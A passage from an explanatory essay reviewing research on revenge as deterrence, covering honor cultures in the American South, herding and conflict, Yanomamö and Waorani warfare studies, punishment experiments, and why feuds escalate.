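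But people learn to expect revenge by seeing it or hearing about it. Someone who took revenge only when others would find out would seem just as fearsome as someone who always did, and he would avoid the risk and effort of secret revenge. Natural selection should therefore favour people who are less vengeful in secret, unless secrets usually leak out, which would make it risky to let an offence go even when nobody seems to be watching. In Crockett's experiment, the desire for revenge weakened in secret but didn't disappear, which is roughly what one would expect if secrets sometimes leaked. However, this explanation is easy to make up after the fact, and nobody knows how often secrets leaked in prehistory.

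A theory that explains both why people take revenge in secret and why they take less of it than in the open risks fitting any result, so it matters which results would count against it. If people took just as much revenge in secret as in the open, it would be hard to argue that revenge is finely adjusted to deter. Nadelhoffer's result points that way, and would be a serious problem if it held up with more people and with victims doing the punishing. If secret revenge disappeared entirely, anger would look like a poor commitment device. If people often hurt only themselves, as Yamagishi found and Buskens did not, neither deterrence nor commitment could explain it.

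The theory also predicts that potential offenders will behave better because they expect revenge. Buskens and colleagues note that proposers offer more when responders can reject the offer than when they have to accept it, which shows that people respond to the prospect of punishment in general. A harder test would be whether potential offenders also expect victims to punish them in secret, and behave better because of it. If they don't expect it, secret revenge is a burden to the people who take it and deters nobody.

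## What do honor cultures show?

Revenge deters only people who expect it, and it is hard to judge a stranger's temper from his face. In some societies, men show that they will retaliate by answering insults in public. Social scientists call a society an honor culture if a man's standing depends on whether others see him answer insults and injuries himself. These societies are a good place to look for the benefits of vengefulness, because their members have little doubt that an insulted man will retaliate.

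### Cattle thieves and distant sheriffs

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen proposed in *Culture of Honor* (1996) that honor cultures arise where wealth is easy to steal and the state is too weak to protect it. Their main example is herding, since a thief can drive away a family's cattle in one night but can't carry off a wheat field. In The University Record's *English cavaliers responsible for Southern predisposition to violence*, Nisbett explains that herders therefore "cultivate a tough image as prevention" and use public quarrels to do it.

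The hypothesis also explains fights over trifles. A man who ignores a rude remark loses nothing directly, but anyone watching may conclude that he would put up with theft too. A man who only pretended to be vindictive would soon be exposed in an honor culture, because every insult gives his neighbours a chance to see whether he retaliates.

Nisbett and Cohen used the idea to explain violence in the American South. Many of its early settlers were Scots-Irish, Protestants from the north of Ireland whose families had come from the lawless border between England and Scotland. More than 200,000 of them left for America between 1717 and 1775, according to *A History of Violence* (Grosjean, 2014). Land on the coast was already taken or too expensive, so they moved inland along the Appalachian Mountains, where courts were scarce. *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett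 and colleagues, 1996) quotes a North Carolina proverb that every man "should be sheriff on his own hearth".

### Southern killings and southern opinions

White men commit homicide more often in the South than in the North. Nisbett and his collaborators found that this is true only of killings that grow out of arguments and other conflicts, not of those committed during another crime, such as a robbery or burglary. If Southerners were simply more lawless, one would expect more of both kinds.

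Grosjean reports that between 2000 and 2007, police arrested white offenders for about 3.4 homicides a year per 100,000 white residents in the average Deep South county, compared with 1.3 in the average northern county and 3.0 in the West, which was also a lawless frontier. The gap between the Deep South and the North was much smaller for black offenders and has not been statistically significant since the end of the 1980s.

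Surveys show a similar pattern. Southern white men were no more likely than others to agree that "many people only learn through violence". But they were more likely to say that a man may kill to defend his house, and to approve of punching a drunk who bumps into a man and his wife in the street. They were also more likely to say that someone who doesn't fight when challenged is "not much of a man". Friedman and Singh's account of how small groups sustain vengeance depends on this sort of contempt.

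Southern institutions may have helped too. H. C. Brearley wrote in 1934 that in much of the South no jury would convict a killer who had been insulted and had warned his victim to take it back or make amends. Cohen and Nisbett also sent employers letters from a fictional job applicant who admitted to a felony conviction, and southern employers sent warmer replies. Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019), a critical review of a textbook Nisbett co-wrote, notes that some of the differences in the replies were not statistically significant.

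None of this evidence rules out other causes. Cohen and colleagues accept that there is some evidence for the usual explanations (heat, poverty and the legacy of slavery), but they think honor is the best single explanation.

### An insult in a corridor

Cohen, Nisbett and two other psychologists then tried to provoke the reaction in a laboratory. They recruited white male students at the University of Michigan, 83 for the first experiment, 173 for the second and 148 for the third. They counted anyone who had lived in the South for at least six years as a southerner, and about 40% of the students met that definition.

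In each experiment, the student walked down a narrow corridor past a man working at a filing cabinet, who was secretly helping the researchers. When the student came back, the man slammed the drawer shut, bumped him with his shoulder and called him an "asshole". A comparison group made the same walk without the insult.

In the first experiment, observers thought insulted southerners looked less amused than insulted northerners. They also thought the southerners looked angrier, but that difference could have been due to chance. The students then wrote an ending to a story in which a man at a party tries to kiss someone else's fiancée. Among southerners, 75% of those who had been insulted wrote an ending with an injury or a threat of one, compared with 20% of those who hadn't. Among northerners, the figures were 41% and 55%.

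In the second experiment, students gave saliva samples before and after the walk. The researchers measured cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress, and testosterone, which tends to rise when people prepare to compete. In the third experiment, soon after the insult, the student met a man 6 feet 3 inches tall and weighing 250 pounds, who was walking down the middle of the corridor. Tables along the walls left room for only one person to pass. The researchers recorded how close the student came to the man before stepping aside.

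| | Insulted southerners | Other southerners | Insulted northerners | Other northerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Average rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Distance at which the student gave way | 0.95 m | 2.74 m | 1.49 m | 1.91 m |

The corridor result is the strongest. Insulted southerners got much closer to the big man than anyone else before giving way, and a gap that large would very rarely arise by chance. Southerners who had not been insulted gave way earliest. Their politeness would make sense if southerners learn that offending a stranger is dangerous.

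The hormone results are weaker than they look. The researchers compared insulted southerners with the other three groups combined, and the differences in cortisol and testosterone only just reached statistical significance. The students' hormone levels also varied widely. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the cortisol gap between insulted southerners and other southerners is no bigger than chance would typically produce, and that the testosterone gap is about 1.4 times that size. Researchers usually look for a gap about twice as big as chance would typically produce.

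The third experiment also tested whether southerners worried about their reputation. Some students met a man who had watched the insult, and guessed how he would rate them on qualities such as courage and manliness. Southerners expected lower ratings than southerners in the comparison group did (about 3.05 out of 5, compared with 3.48), while northerners expected nearly the same ratings as their comparison group. The southerners did not rate themselves any lower, so the damage they felt was to their reputation.

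But southerners who were alone with the man who insulted them reacted about as strongly as those with an audience. Cohen and colleagues think this is because the witnesses were strangers the students would never see again. A habit of answering insults may also persist when nobody is watching, which would make it more like the commitment device Frank described. The men in Zurich who paid to punish cheats in secret showed a similar tendency.

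### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

Replication Index reported in 2019 that, as far as its author knew, nobody had tried to replicate these experiments. It also argued that only the corridor result is clear, and that the textbook leaves out the many measures on which the insult had no special effect on southerners. For example, the insult didn't lead them to choose stronger electric shocks to show their toughness, or to see more hostility in ambiguous situations.

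Cohen and colleagues reported these null results themselves, and took them to mean that southerners react only when their honor is really at stake. Replication Index objects that some results can be significant and others not without the effects being different. This is only partly fair, because the researchers tested some of the differences directly. In the first experiment, for example, the insult affected southerners' endings for the party story significantly more than their explanations of why a man needed an ambulance.

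The differences in anger and amusement seen in the first experiment were weak and inconsistent in the other two, perhaps because the students had to chew gum and keep quiet. Cohen and colleagues asked for more research, including at a southern university, since southerners in Michigan might have been touchy only because they were in the minority.

Cohen (1998) cites two later papers alongside the original experiments, but they came from his own group, so they are not independent confirmation. Researchers in the Netherlands came closer when they had someone bump into and insult half of a group of 42 male train passengers. Among the insulted men, those who believed strongly in honor were angrier and less fearful than those who did not. This supports a link between honor and anger, but the study was small and provides no evidence about the American South.

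### Is it the herds or the weak law?

Evidence that herding causes violence is mixed. In *Herding and Homicide*, Chu, Loftin and Rivera (2000) tested Nisbett and Andrew Reaves's claim that herding explains differences in homicide within the rural South. Grosjean lists a 2002 paper by the same researchers among several in which researchers struggled to find a reliable link between homicide and local conditions, particular groups of settlers or forms of social organization. Comparisons of homicide rates across countries also provide little support for the herding explanation.

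Grosjean, an economist, thought that these tests failed because they looked at one cause at a time. She used the census of 1790, which recorded where settlers came from, to find the share of Scots-Irish in about 145 counties, and compared it with homicide rates from 2000 to 2007. (Her Scots-Irish include Scots who came directly from Scotland.)

In the Deep South, which in her data means Virginia and the Carolinas, each additional percentage point of Scots-Irish in a county's 1790 population was associated with about 25% more homicides by white offenders. The figure was 18% when she compared only counties in the same state. In the northern counties, a larger Scots-Irish share in 1790 was not associated with more homicide.

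The details fit the hypothesis fairly well. The extra killings in the South were mostly between acquaintances, and the killers tended to use a handgun or a blunt object such as a hammer. Counties with more Scots-Irish did not have consistently more robbery or drunkenness. German settlers, who came at about the same time and for similar reasons, had no similar effect on killings.

The Scots-Irish had been violent in the North as well. Between 1676 and 1800 they made up less than 4% of the population of New England and Virginia but 18% of those who committed homicides. Grosjean thinks their descendants stayed violent only where the law was weak. Southern counties set up governments on average two to three decades later than northern ones, and so got sheriffs, courts and jails later. They also had fewer newspapers, which she takes as a sign that officials faced less scrutiny. The link between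 Scots-Irish settlement and homicide was stronger in counties that were newer or had fewer newspapers, although for white offenders only the newspaper result is clear.

She also looked at the number of sheep and hogs in each county in 1840, and found that livestock did not predict violence by itself. It mattered only in the South, where the link between Scots-Irish settlement and homicide was stronger in counties with more animals. This suggests that weak law matters more than herds.

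Grosjean's southern results depend on only 39 Deep South counties, where the Scots-Irish made up about 3% of the population on average. Such a small group could raise a county's homicide rate by as much as she estimates only if many of their neighbours adopted their habits. Grosjean believes this happened, but her data can't confirm it.

### Adding a sheriff to the trust game

Friedman and Singh's trust game has no police, but adding some shows why honor might depend on weak law. As before, a partner gets 1 for honouring a stranger's trust and 2 for betraying it, and a truster with a taste for revenge v gives up v to inflict 2v of harm. Now suppose a sheriff catches betrayers with probability q and fines them 2. On average, a partner who betrays her gets

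2 − 2q − 2v

He keeps his word if this is less than 1, which means v must be greater than 0.5 − q. With no sheriff, she needs a v above 0.5 to be safe. If the sheriff catches three in ten betrayers, a v above 0.2 is enough. If he catches more than half, she is safe without any taste for revenge.

The table shows the truster's average material payoff if people can read each other's tempers perfectly and make mistakes 5% of the time:

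| Taste for revenge | No sheriff | Sheriff catches 30% | Sheriff catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | −0.045 | −0.045 | 0.855 |
| v = 0.3 | −0.059 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| v = 0.6 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.827 |

The most successful temper gets milder as policing improves. With a good sheriff, avenging accidental betrayals is pure loss.

Vengefulness should spread quickly without a sheriff once enough people have it, because a mild person then does far worse than a vengeful one. It should fade slowly under a good sheriff, because a vengeful person does only slightly worse than a mild one. This may help explain why Grosjean still found traces of Scots-Irish settlement two centuries later. She found that its influence on homicide was much stronger in the early twentieth century and has been falling steadily since the early 1980s. A real sheriff would also arrest avengers, which should speed up the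 decline.

More elaborate models give similar results. Grosjean cites one by Silverman (2004), in which people use violence to build a reputation and a culture of honor can emerge when law enforcement is weak. Nowak, Gelfand and colleagues (2016) simulated a population that included aggressive people and people who defended their honor. Those who defended their honor survived when the authorities were ineffective, but they depended on the aggressive people, since toughness is wasted effort when nobody attacks. The numbers of the two types rose and fell like those of predators and prey, and both died out when the authorities were reliable.

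### The code of the street

If weak law is the main cause, honor cultures should also appear in places without livestock. Cohen and colleagues cite the sociologist Elijah Anderson's *The Code of the Streets* (1994) as evidence of one in the United States. Anderson described poor inner-city neighbourhoods where many residents did not trust the police to come when called or to treat them fairly. Young people there learned to demand respect and to treat a bump or a long stare as a challenge. Someone who let it pass could expect more trouble. Even parents who hated violence often taught their children to stand up for themselves, because looking weak seemed more dangerous.

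The parallel with the herders is close, since jackets, jewellery and cash are as easy to steal as cattle. But people who disliked the code also felt pressure to follow it, which is harder to explain as an inherited taste for revenge. In a neighbourhood where others attack anyone who backs down, even a calm person has reason to fight. He would retaliate to protect himself, and could stop as soon as he moved somewhere safer. This doesn't settle whether the code made anyone safer.

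### Herders around the world

Cao, Enke and colleagues ran the widest test in *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor* (2025). They used anthropologists' records to estimate how much of each ethnic group's living came from herding before industrialization, and matched these groups to about 7,000 present-day language groups. They then counted deadly conflicts in each group's territory from 1989 to 2016, excluding wars between states. Most were small, and the typical clash involving government forces killed two people.

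Within the same country, groups whose ancestors relied more on herding had more conflict. An increase of one standard deviation in herding was associated with an increase of about a tenth of a standard deviation in conflict, which is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. The link remained when Cao and colleagues controlled for population density, terrain, ethnic divisions and many other factors.

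If a group's territory had been peaceful the year before, a history of herding made no difference to how much conflict it had. If there had been conflict, herding groups had more of it than other groups. In monthly data, this effect was strongest just after a clash and had disappeared by about the fourth month. This is what one would expect if herders' descendants are no more likely to start fights but more likely to avenge them.

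Cao and colleagues also searched written descriptions of about 130,000 conflict events in Africa for words related to revenge and found such words in only 1,973, though many descriptions were too short to mention a motive. Groups with a stronger herding tradition were more likely to have had conflicts that involved revenge, but not significantly more likely to have had only conflicts with no mention of it.

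In a survey of people in 75 countries, those living in regions with more herding ancestry also said they were more willing to punish unfair treatment and to take revenge even at a loss to themselves. The difference was small, about 7% of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of herding ancestry. Herding peoples' folktales also involve violence and punishment more often.

Herding predicts violence in Cao and colleagues' study, whereas livestock did not in Grosjean's counties. However, she counted animals where settlers lived in 1840, while Cao and colleagues measured how people's ancestors had lived, regardless of how those people live now. Both results fit the idea that parents pass on a habit of revenge that persists after families stop herding.

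Weak local policing is a possible alternative explanation. If former herding regions have fewer police, people there may retaliate because nobody else will punish the killers, and conflicts would last longer even without an honor culture. Comparing groups within one country removes differences between national governments, but not between a capital city and a remote district. Cao and colleagues reply that such a hidden factor would have to increase revenge killings without increasing other conflicts. Weak policing could do that to some extent, but it wouldn't explain the folktales.

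In peaceful times, herding groups suffer about as many attacks as other groups, although one might expect fewer if a reputation for revenge deters attacks. Cao and colleagues consider this consistent with deterrence, because strong norms of revenge do not lead to more conflict until a first attack occurs. They suggest that first attacks happen through misunderstandings, or because an attacker gains from a conflict that harms his group.

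This is only weak evidence for deterrence, though. Herds tempt thieves, so an equal number of attacks could mean that fear of revenge cancels out the temptation, or that neither has much effect. The global data can't settle this because they include only clashes in which someone died. They include the killings when a thief attacks and the herder's family avenges a death, but not the thefts that a herder's reputation prevented.

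## Do avengers come out ahead?

Prevented thefts leave no record, so another way to test the theory is to see whether avengers fare better than other people. Anthropologists have compared their numbers of wives and children in two peoples of the Amazon forest, and got opposite results.

### Killers and their children

Napoleon Chagnon spent 50 months over 23 years among the Yanomamö, who garden and hunt on the border between Venezuela and Brazil. They had no judges or formal laws, so a man depended on his relatives for protection. After a killing, the victim's close kin might raid the killer's village, hoping to shoot him but willing to shoot almost anyone who lived there.

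A Yanomamö man who has killed goes through a purification ritual, and people then call him an *unokai*. In *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population* (1988), Chagnon counted 137 living unokais in 12 villages and compared them with 243 men who had not killed, though he had to estimate everyone's age.

| Age | Killers | Their average children | Their average wives | Other men | Their average children | Their average wives |
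|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 78 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 25–30 | 14 | 1.57 | 0.93 | 58 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 31–40 | 43 | 2.83 | 1.14 | 61 | 2.02 | 0.97 |
| 41 and over | 75 | 6.99 | 2.09 | 46 | 4.19 | 1.17 |
| All | 137 | 4.91 | 1.63 | 243 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The study became famous for the bottom row, where killers had three times as many children as other men. But the killers were also much older. More than half were over 40, while about a third of the other men were under 25. If the other men had been as old as the killers, they would have averaged about 3.0 children and 1.0 wife, and the killers' lead in children would fall to about 60%. Ferguson (2015), in *History, explanation, and war among the Yanomami*, gets almost the same figure using a different method. He also objects that Chagnon kept writing that killers had three times as many children as men of the same age,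 which the table does not show.

Chagnon thought killers did better because the Yanomamö admire men who avenge their relatives, which makes them attractive as husbands, and because some of them took women by force. He did not claim to know how much of their success came from revenge. He found that killers did not come disproportionately from bigger families, which also help a man to marry. The three largest descent groups contained 49.4% of the population and 48.9% of the killers.

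### How much of the lead survives?

Age still distorts the comparison within each age group, since a man of 39 has had longer than a man of 31 both to kill and to father children. Headmen also complicate it, because they usually have several wives and 12 of the 13 in the sample were killers. According to Ferguson, Chagnon recalculated the figures without headmen in 1989 and found that killers still had significantly more children in every age group except 31 to 40. Another critic, Douglas Fry, estimated that age and headmen together explain between 56% and 104% of the killers' lead. Ferguson takes 80% as a middle value, which leaves killers about 13% ahead.

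The blog post *Yanomami Warfare*, on Traditions of Conflict, defends Chagnon's inclusion of headmen. It argues that if a man has to kill to become headman, leaving headmen out hides one of the main rewards for killing. This is a reasonable point, but we can't tell from the figures whether killing won these men their position or whether ambitious men with many supporters tended both to kill and to become headmen.

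A more serious problem is that Chagnon left out dead men and their children. A killer in his thirties had 2.83 children on average, whereas a man over 40 who had never killed had 4.19. Ferguson points out that a killer who died in his thirties would therefore leave fewer children than a peaceful man who lived on. Whether this cancels the killers' lead depends on how many of them die young. If we assume for simplicity that no peaceful man does, then by the table's figures two thirds of killers would have to die in their thirties before killers as a group fell behind. If killers who survive are only 13% ahead, as Ferguson thinks, about 28% would be enough. Violence caused roughly 30% of deaths among adult men in these villages, so the smaller figure is plausible.

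Chagnon had anticipated the objection. Of 15 people who had recently died by violence, four were women and nine were men under 30, and he thought that few if any of them had killed. This suggests that established killers were not dying in large numbers. But a young man who died attempting his first killing would also be a victim who had never killed, so the evidence can't rule out that many men died this way. Davi Kopenawa, a Yanomami shaman and activist whom Ferguson quotes, remembers that raiding stopped in his youth once the most aggressive warriors on both sides were dead.

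Critics also doubt that the ritual identifies killers. According to the blog Singing to the Plants (2009), a man might go through it after shooting an arrow into a corpse, or after sending a spirit to kill an enemy. Chagnon never went on a raid and relied on cross-checking several people's accounts. This matters less for the theory of deterrence than it seems to, because a man who becomes an unokai by shooting a corpse gains an avenger's reputation with little of the risk. If men like him had many children, the table would partly reflect the value of looking vengeful.

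### Warriors who did worse

The Waorani of Ecuador had the highest homicide rate anthropologists have recorded. They numbered about 500 when missionaries first made peaceful contact with them in 1958. Stephen Beckerman and his colleagues interviewed 121 elders and reconstructed the raiding histories of 95 men. To avoid the weaknesses in Chagnon's study, they included the dead as well as the living, accounted for age, and ranked men by how many raids they had joined.

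According to the press release *Warriors do not always get the girl* (2009), more aggressive Waorani men had no more wives or children than milder men, and fewer of their children survived to reproductive age. Their wives and children did not live longer either, although one would expect them to if a fierce husband kept a family safe. *When cooperation begets cooperation* reports that two men took part in or set off the vast majority of the raids, until other Waorani killed both of them in revenge.

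Beckerman and his colleagues think the two peoples differ because the Yanomamö had periods of peace between wars, when a warrior could enjoy his standing and raise a family. The Waorani had no custom of stopping once the deaths were roughly even, and might raid over something from their grandparents' time. The Yanomamö population had been growing for two centuries, while the Waorani seemed to be wiping themselves out.

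The two studies also compared different groups. Chagnon compared men who had killed at least once with men who never had, and 60% of the killers had taken part in only one killing. Beckerman and his colleagues compared warriors who raided often with warriors who raided less. Both could be right if some willingness to take revenge is useful but a great deal is ruinous. Chagnon made a similar point in reply to Ferguson, saying that excessively violent men might not do well, but that men who killed in moderation seemed to have more children than men who never killed.

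Traditions of Conflict describes research by Luke Glowacki and Richard Wrangham among the Nyangatom, herders in East Africa. Men who joined more small stealth raids had more reproductive success, but men who fought in more large battles, which were riskier, did not. Raiding probably made it easier for men to collect the bridewealth they needed to marry. If so, their success came from plunder and is not evidence that revenge increases reproductive success.

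That ambiguity affects all three studies. A count of killings or raids includes both men who start violence and men who retaliate, but the commitment theory predicts a benefit only for those who retaliate. Chagnon's figures are the most relevant because most victims of the Yanomamö killers died in revenge raids, though some killings arose from sexual jealousy within a village.

### Students who paid to punish

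In experiments, researchers can separate punishment from plunder and calculate exactly what each person earns. Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners don't punish*, had 104 Boston-area students play a repeated game in pairs. In each round, students in the control group could cooperate, which helped their partner at their own expense, or defect, which protected their own earnings. Other students could also pay to reduce their partner's earnings.

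Harvard's *Punishment doesn't earn rewards* (2008) reports that students cooperated more when they could punish each other, but they earned no more on average, since punishing takes money from both the punisher and the person punished. The five highest earners never punished, and those who earned least tended to punish most.

The winners did retaliate, though, by withholding cooperation from partners who defected, which spared them the cost of punishing. They played something close to tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. The experiment did not test people who meet only once, for whom vengefulness should matter more.

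Bad luck with partners may also explain some of the link between punishing and earning little. A student whose partner kept defecting would earn less and have more reason to punish, even if punishing did not itself reduce earnings. In the experiment, partners could learn that a student was willing to punish only by being punished, so students had to pay to punish before they could benefit from a reputation for it. Frank's hot-tempered farmer is better off than these students because his neighbour already knows about his temper.

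Dreber and colleagues concluded that costly punishment "might force people to submit, but not to cooperate", as quoted in National Geographic's *Winners don't punish*. Submission is a poor result for a partnership, but it may be enough for deterrence, since the farmer needs the neighbour to keep the gate shut, not to help with the harvest. Even so, the experiment is evidence against any claim that a taste for revenge benefits people in general, because the avengers in it mostly lost.

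### Does a fierce reputation protect anyone?

The Yanomamö told Chagnon that other villages attack a group less often if it has a reputation for swift retaliation, and he saw one group suffer for lacking one. In January 1965, raiders killed the headman of a village of about 75 people. His followers were so demoralized that they refused to take revenge for about a year, and took refuge with neighbouring villages. As their hosts realized that the visitors would not fight, they grew bolder, openly seducing the visitors' women and taking several by force. The group regained its independence only after a series of revenge raids, which were still going on ten years later.

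This is the clearest example of what a reputation for cowardice can lead to, but it is a single case, and the group had also just lost its leader and its home. Chagnon's figures give less support for deterrence. Killers lost about as many close relatives to violence as other men did, though they should have lost fewer if they deterred attacks. He gives two possible reasons. Villages often split, so a killer may have relatives living too far away for him to protect. And if he does deter attacks on his own village, he protects everyone in it, including the men who never fight.

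Raiders would shoot almost anyone in an enemy village, so a killer's neighbours share both the danger he creates and the safety he provides. Neither effect would show up in a comparison of killers with other men in the same village, so researchers would have to compare villages with many avengers to villages with few.

Gangs are easier to compare as groups, since the police record who has killed whom. In *Murder by Structure* (2009), the sociologist Andrew Papachristos mapped gang murders in Chicago as a network, in which each killing links the killer's gang to the victim's. He found that murders created lasting conflicts between gangs, whatever the individual motives. Killings then spread through the network like an epidemic, as gangs responded to the violence around them and fought over dominance.

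So a gang that answers a murder in order to look strong may suffer another in return. This is evidence against the idea that retaliation restores safety once fighting has begun. It is weaker evidence about whether a reputation prevents fights from starting, because two gangs that avoid each other out of fear have no murders between them, just like two gangs that have never met.

### Counting attacks that never happened

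In a hypothetical group of 100 herders, half are known to be vengeful and half are known to be mild. In one year, thieves rob 20 mild herders and 5 vengeful ones. Each victim loses 10 sheep to the thieves, and each vengeful victim loses another 20 in the fight that follows. The mild herders lose 200 sheep, an average of 4 each, and the vengeful ones lose 150, an average of 3 each.

The vengeful herders come out ahead, but a researcher who had only records of fights would see five, all involving vengeful men, and might conclude that a bad temper is dangerous. If the thieves had robbed eight vengeful herders instead of five, those herders would have lost 4.8 sheep each and the researcher would have been right. Records of fights alone can't distinguish between the two cases, because they leave out how many thieves stayed away.

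The bias can go in either direction. Living among thieves may make people vengeful, which would make vengefulness look more dangerous than it is. Or perhaps only strong people can risk having a temper, which would make vengefulness look safer than it is.

A laboratory experiment can solve most of these problems, because players can attack in every round and the experimenter sees when they choose not to. The experimenter could give randomly chosen players a visible record of retaliating and charge them for any later revenge. If these players still finished with more money than the rest, their reputation would have earned them more than their revenge cost. However, the sums would be small, and nobody would risk being killed.

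To learn whether avengers come out ahead outside the laboratory, researchers would need to record people's reputations before any trouble started, then follow everyone for decades, including those who died or fled. They would have to count thefts and threats as well as killings. Kim Hill, an anthropologist who supports Chagnon, has called for a design that controls for age and anything else that might influence both killing and family size. To detect whether avengers protect their neighbours, researchers would also have to compare whole groups that faced similar dangers.

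The Waorani might once have provided something close to a test of whether a reputation for revenge protects people. Missionaries took 14 years to bring peace to every section of the population, so some groups presumably gave up revenge while others nearby were still raiding. If the raiders had turned on the groups that no longer retaliated, that would have been strong evidence that such a reputation does protect people, although the missionaries may also have protected those groups.

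## Why do feuds escalate?

A reputation for revenge protects someone only until the first attack. The victim then has to retaliate, and if the attackers are vengeful too, they will want to avenge the retaliation. A series of such attacks between two groups is a feud. Friedman and Singh's trust game excludes feuds because a partner who suffers revenge never gets a turn to retaliate.

The Hatfields and the McCoys, whose feud opens Frank's book, lived on opposite sides of a river between West Virginia and Kentucky. In 1878 Randolph McCoy accused Floyd Hatfield of stealing a hog. A local court sided with Hatfield, and two years later two McCoys killed a man who had testified for him. In 1882 three of Randolph's sons stabbed and shot Ellison Hatfield in an election-day fight. Ellison's relatives seized the three, waited until he died, then tied them to bushes and shot them. On New Year's Day 1888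 a party of Hatfields set fire to Randolph's cabin and killed another of his sons and one of his daughters.

Even if each side in a feud wants only to get even, the killing may continue, in part because the two sides seldom agree on when they are even.

### Two accounts of one offence

Psychologists use the term "magnitude gap" for the difference between how serious a harm seems to the perpetrator and to the victim. Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman explored it in *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict* (1990) by asking 63 people to write about a time when someone had angered them and a time when they had angered someone else. Perpetrators tended to describe an understandable act that was over, while victims described an arbitrary or senseless act and dwelt on the lasting harm. Nearly everyone wrote both kinds of story, so the difference can't be explained by victims being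 more sensitive people.

The accounts also suggested that victims often hold back their anger several times before they show it. If a man ignores four rude remarks and loses his temper at the fifth, he is reacting to all five, but the person who made them sees an outburst over one.

In *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories* (Stillwell and Baumeister, 1997), participants read a story, identified with either the victim or the perpetrator, and retold it. Both groups distorted the story more than a control group did. Those who identified with the victim added details that made the offence worse, while those who identified with the perpetrator left things out and found excuses. Everyone read the same story, so the difference can't be explained by people choosing worse incidents when they write as victims.

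The gap between how victims and offenders judge the same harm does not always appear. *The Victim & Offender Magnitude Gap* (Peters, 2023), a master's thesis that reviews 21 papers, finds it consistently when people recall real incidents but less reliably when they imagine them. In a study of 107 couples, offenders thought they had done more harm than their partners reported. In other studies, victims in happier relationships judged their partners' offences less harshly. People who know and value each other may therefore disagree less about the harm, but this is unlikely to help feuding families who hardly speak.

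### When the avenger thinks the score is even

An avenger is first a victim and then a perpetrator, so he can misjudge both the offence and his revenge in his own favour. In *Real-life revenge may not effectively deter norm violations*, Elshout, Nelissen and colleagues (2019) asked 139 members of a Dutch survey panel to describe a time they had taken revenge. The avengers rated the severity of the offence and of their revenge from 1 to 7, and three outsiders read the descriptions and rated both on the same scale.

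| Average severity (1–7) | Original offence | Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Avengers | 5.86 | 2.80 |
| Outsiders | 3.26 | 3.32 |

The avengers thought their revenge was less severe than the offence, while the outsiders thought the two were about equally severe. The outsiders had only the avengers' accounts, which probably made the offence look worse and the revenge milder than neutral accounts would have.

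Avengers and their targets tend to judge revenge in their own favor. *Your act is worse than mine* (2017) compared avengers, targets and independent raters, and found that avengers and targets each thought the other person's act was worse than their own. Stillwell, Baumeister and Del Priore (2008) had 83 people write about a time they took revenge and a time someone took revenge on them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Complicated Psychology of Revenge* (2011), participants thought their own revenge had restored a fair balance but the revenge they had suffered was excessive.

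After an act of revenge, the avenger believes the matter is closed, but the target believes he is owed something. If the target then retaliates, the avenger sees a fresh attack. Ent and Parton (2020), in *I Avenge; Others Aggress*, found that people were more likely to describe harm as revenge when they had done it than when it was done to them. The difference was small to moderate, at 0.45 and 0.36 standard deviations in their two studies.

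People can easily mistake revenge for an unprovoked attack because it often comes late and in a different form from the original offence. In the Dutch study, only 14% of avengers acted within a minute, and nearly half waited a week or more. Where the researchers could match a single offence to a single act of revenge, the two were of the same kind only 28% of the time. In the other cases, people answered an insult with damage to property, for instance, or a betrayal with gossip. Elshout and colleagues conclude that much real revenge is badly suited to deterrence. Revenge can also start a new quarrel, because a target who doesn't connect it with anything he did has a new grievance.

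The avenger may not be satisfied either. In an experiment by Mario Gollwitzer and colleagues, participants could take raffle tickets away from a partner who had kept almost all of them. Participants who took revenge then received a reply from the partner. They felt more satisfied than people who had taken no revenge only if the partner admitted that the loss was a response to his selfishness, and not if the reply was indignant. A feuding family that thinks the revenge was excessive is unlikely to make such an admission.

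### Pressing back harder

Escalation also happens between people who have nothing to excuse, so self-serving memories can't explain all of it. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003), six pairs of people took turns pressing on each other's fingers. A machine first pressed one person's left index finger with 0.25 newtons of force, about the weight of 25 grams. That person then pressed the partner's finger for three seconds, trying to match the force they had just felt, and the partner did the same in return. Neither knew what instructions the other had.

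Partners took turns trying to return exactly the force they had received, but the force rose in every pair, by an average of 38% per turn. After eight turns it had risen by 3.2 newtons, to roughly the weight of 350 grams.

To find out why, Shergill and colleagues had 12 other people match a force applied to their own finger. When they pressed the finger directly, they pressed too hard. When they used a joystick that controlled the machine, they were much more accurate. The researchers concluded that the brain predicts the sensations its own movements cause and filters some of them out, so a force feels about half as strong when a person produces it himself. This could explain why two scuffling children each insist that the other hit harder. The finding doesn't apply directly to a stolen hog or a lawsuit, since the filter works on touch.

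Experiments with money come closer to a quarrel over property. *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take* (Keysar, Converse, Wang and Epley, 2008) reports five experiments with the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum. Some dictators started with $100 and gave part of it to the other player, while others started with nothing and took part of the other player's $100. When the other players had the chance to respond, they repaid giving in equal measure but responded more selfishly to taking, even if they had ended up with the same amount.

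Keysar told Scientific American that people thought a player who gave them $50 was more generous than one who took $30 of their $100 and left them with $70. A taker who looks at the final division may therefore think he has been generous, while the other player feels robbed. According to Keysar in Medical Xpress (2008), the person who gives a slight doesn't realize how strongly the other feels it, and the other can't imagine that he doesn't realize. He said that this is how "small slights could escalate to unbelievable, irrational feuds".

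### The arithmetic of getting even

Suppose each side feels a blow as 1.4 times as hard as the other side meant it to be, which is close to the rate of increase in the finger experiment. If the victim returns the force he felt, his reply is 1.4 times the first blow. The other side feels that reply as 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 times the first blow and returns that. The eighth reply is 1.4⁸, or about 15, times the first blow, even though each side was only trying to get even.

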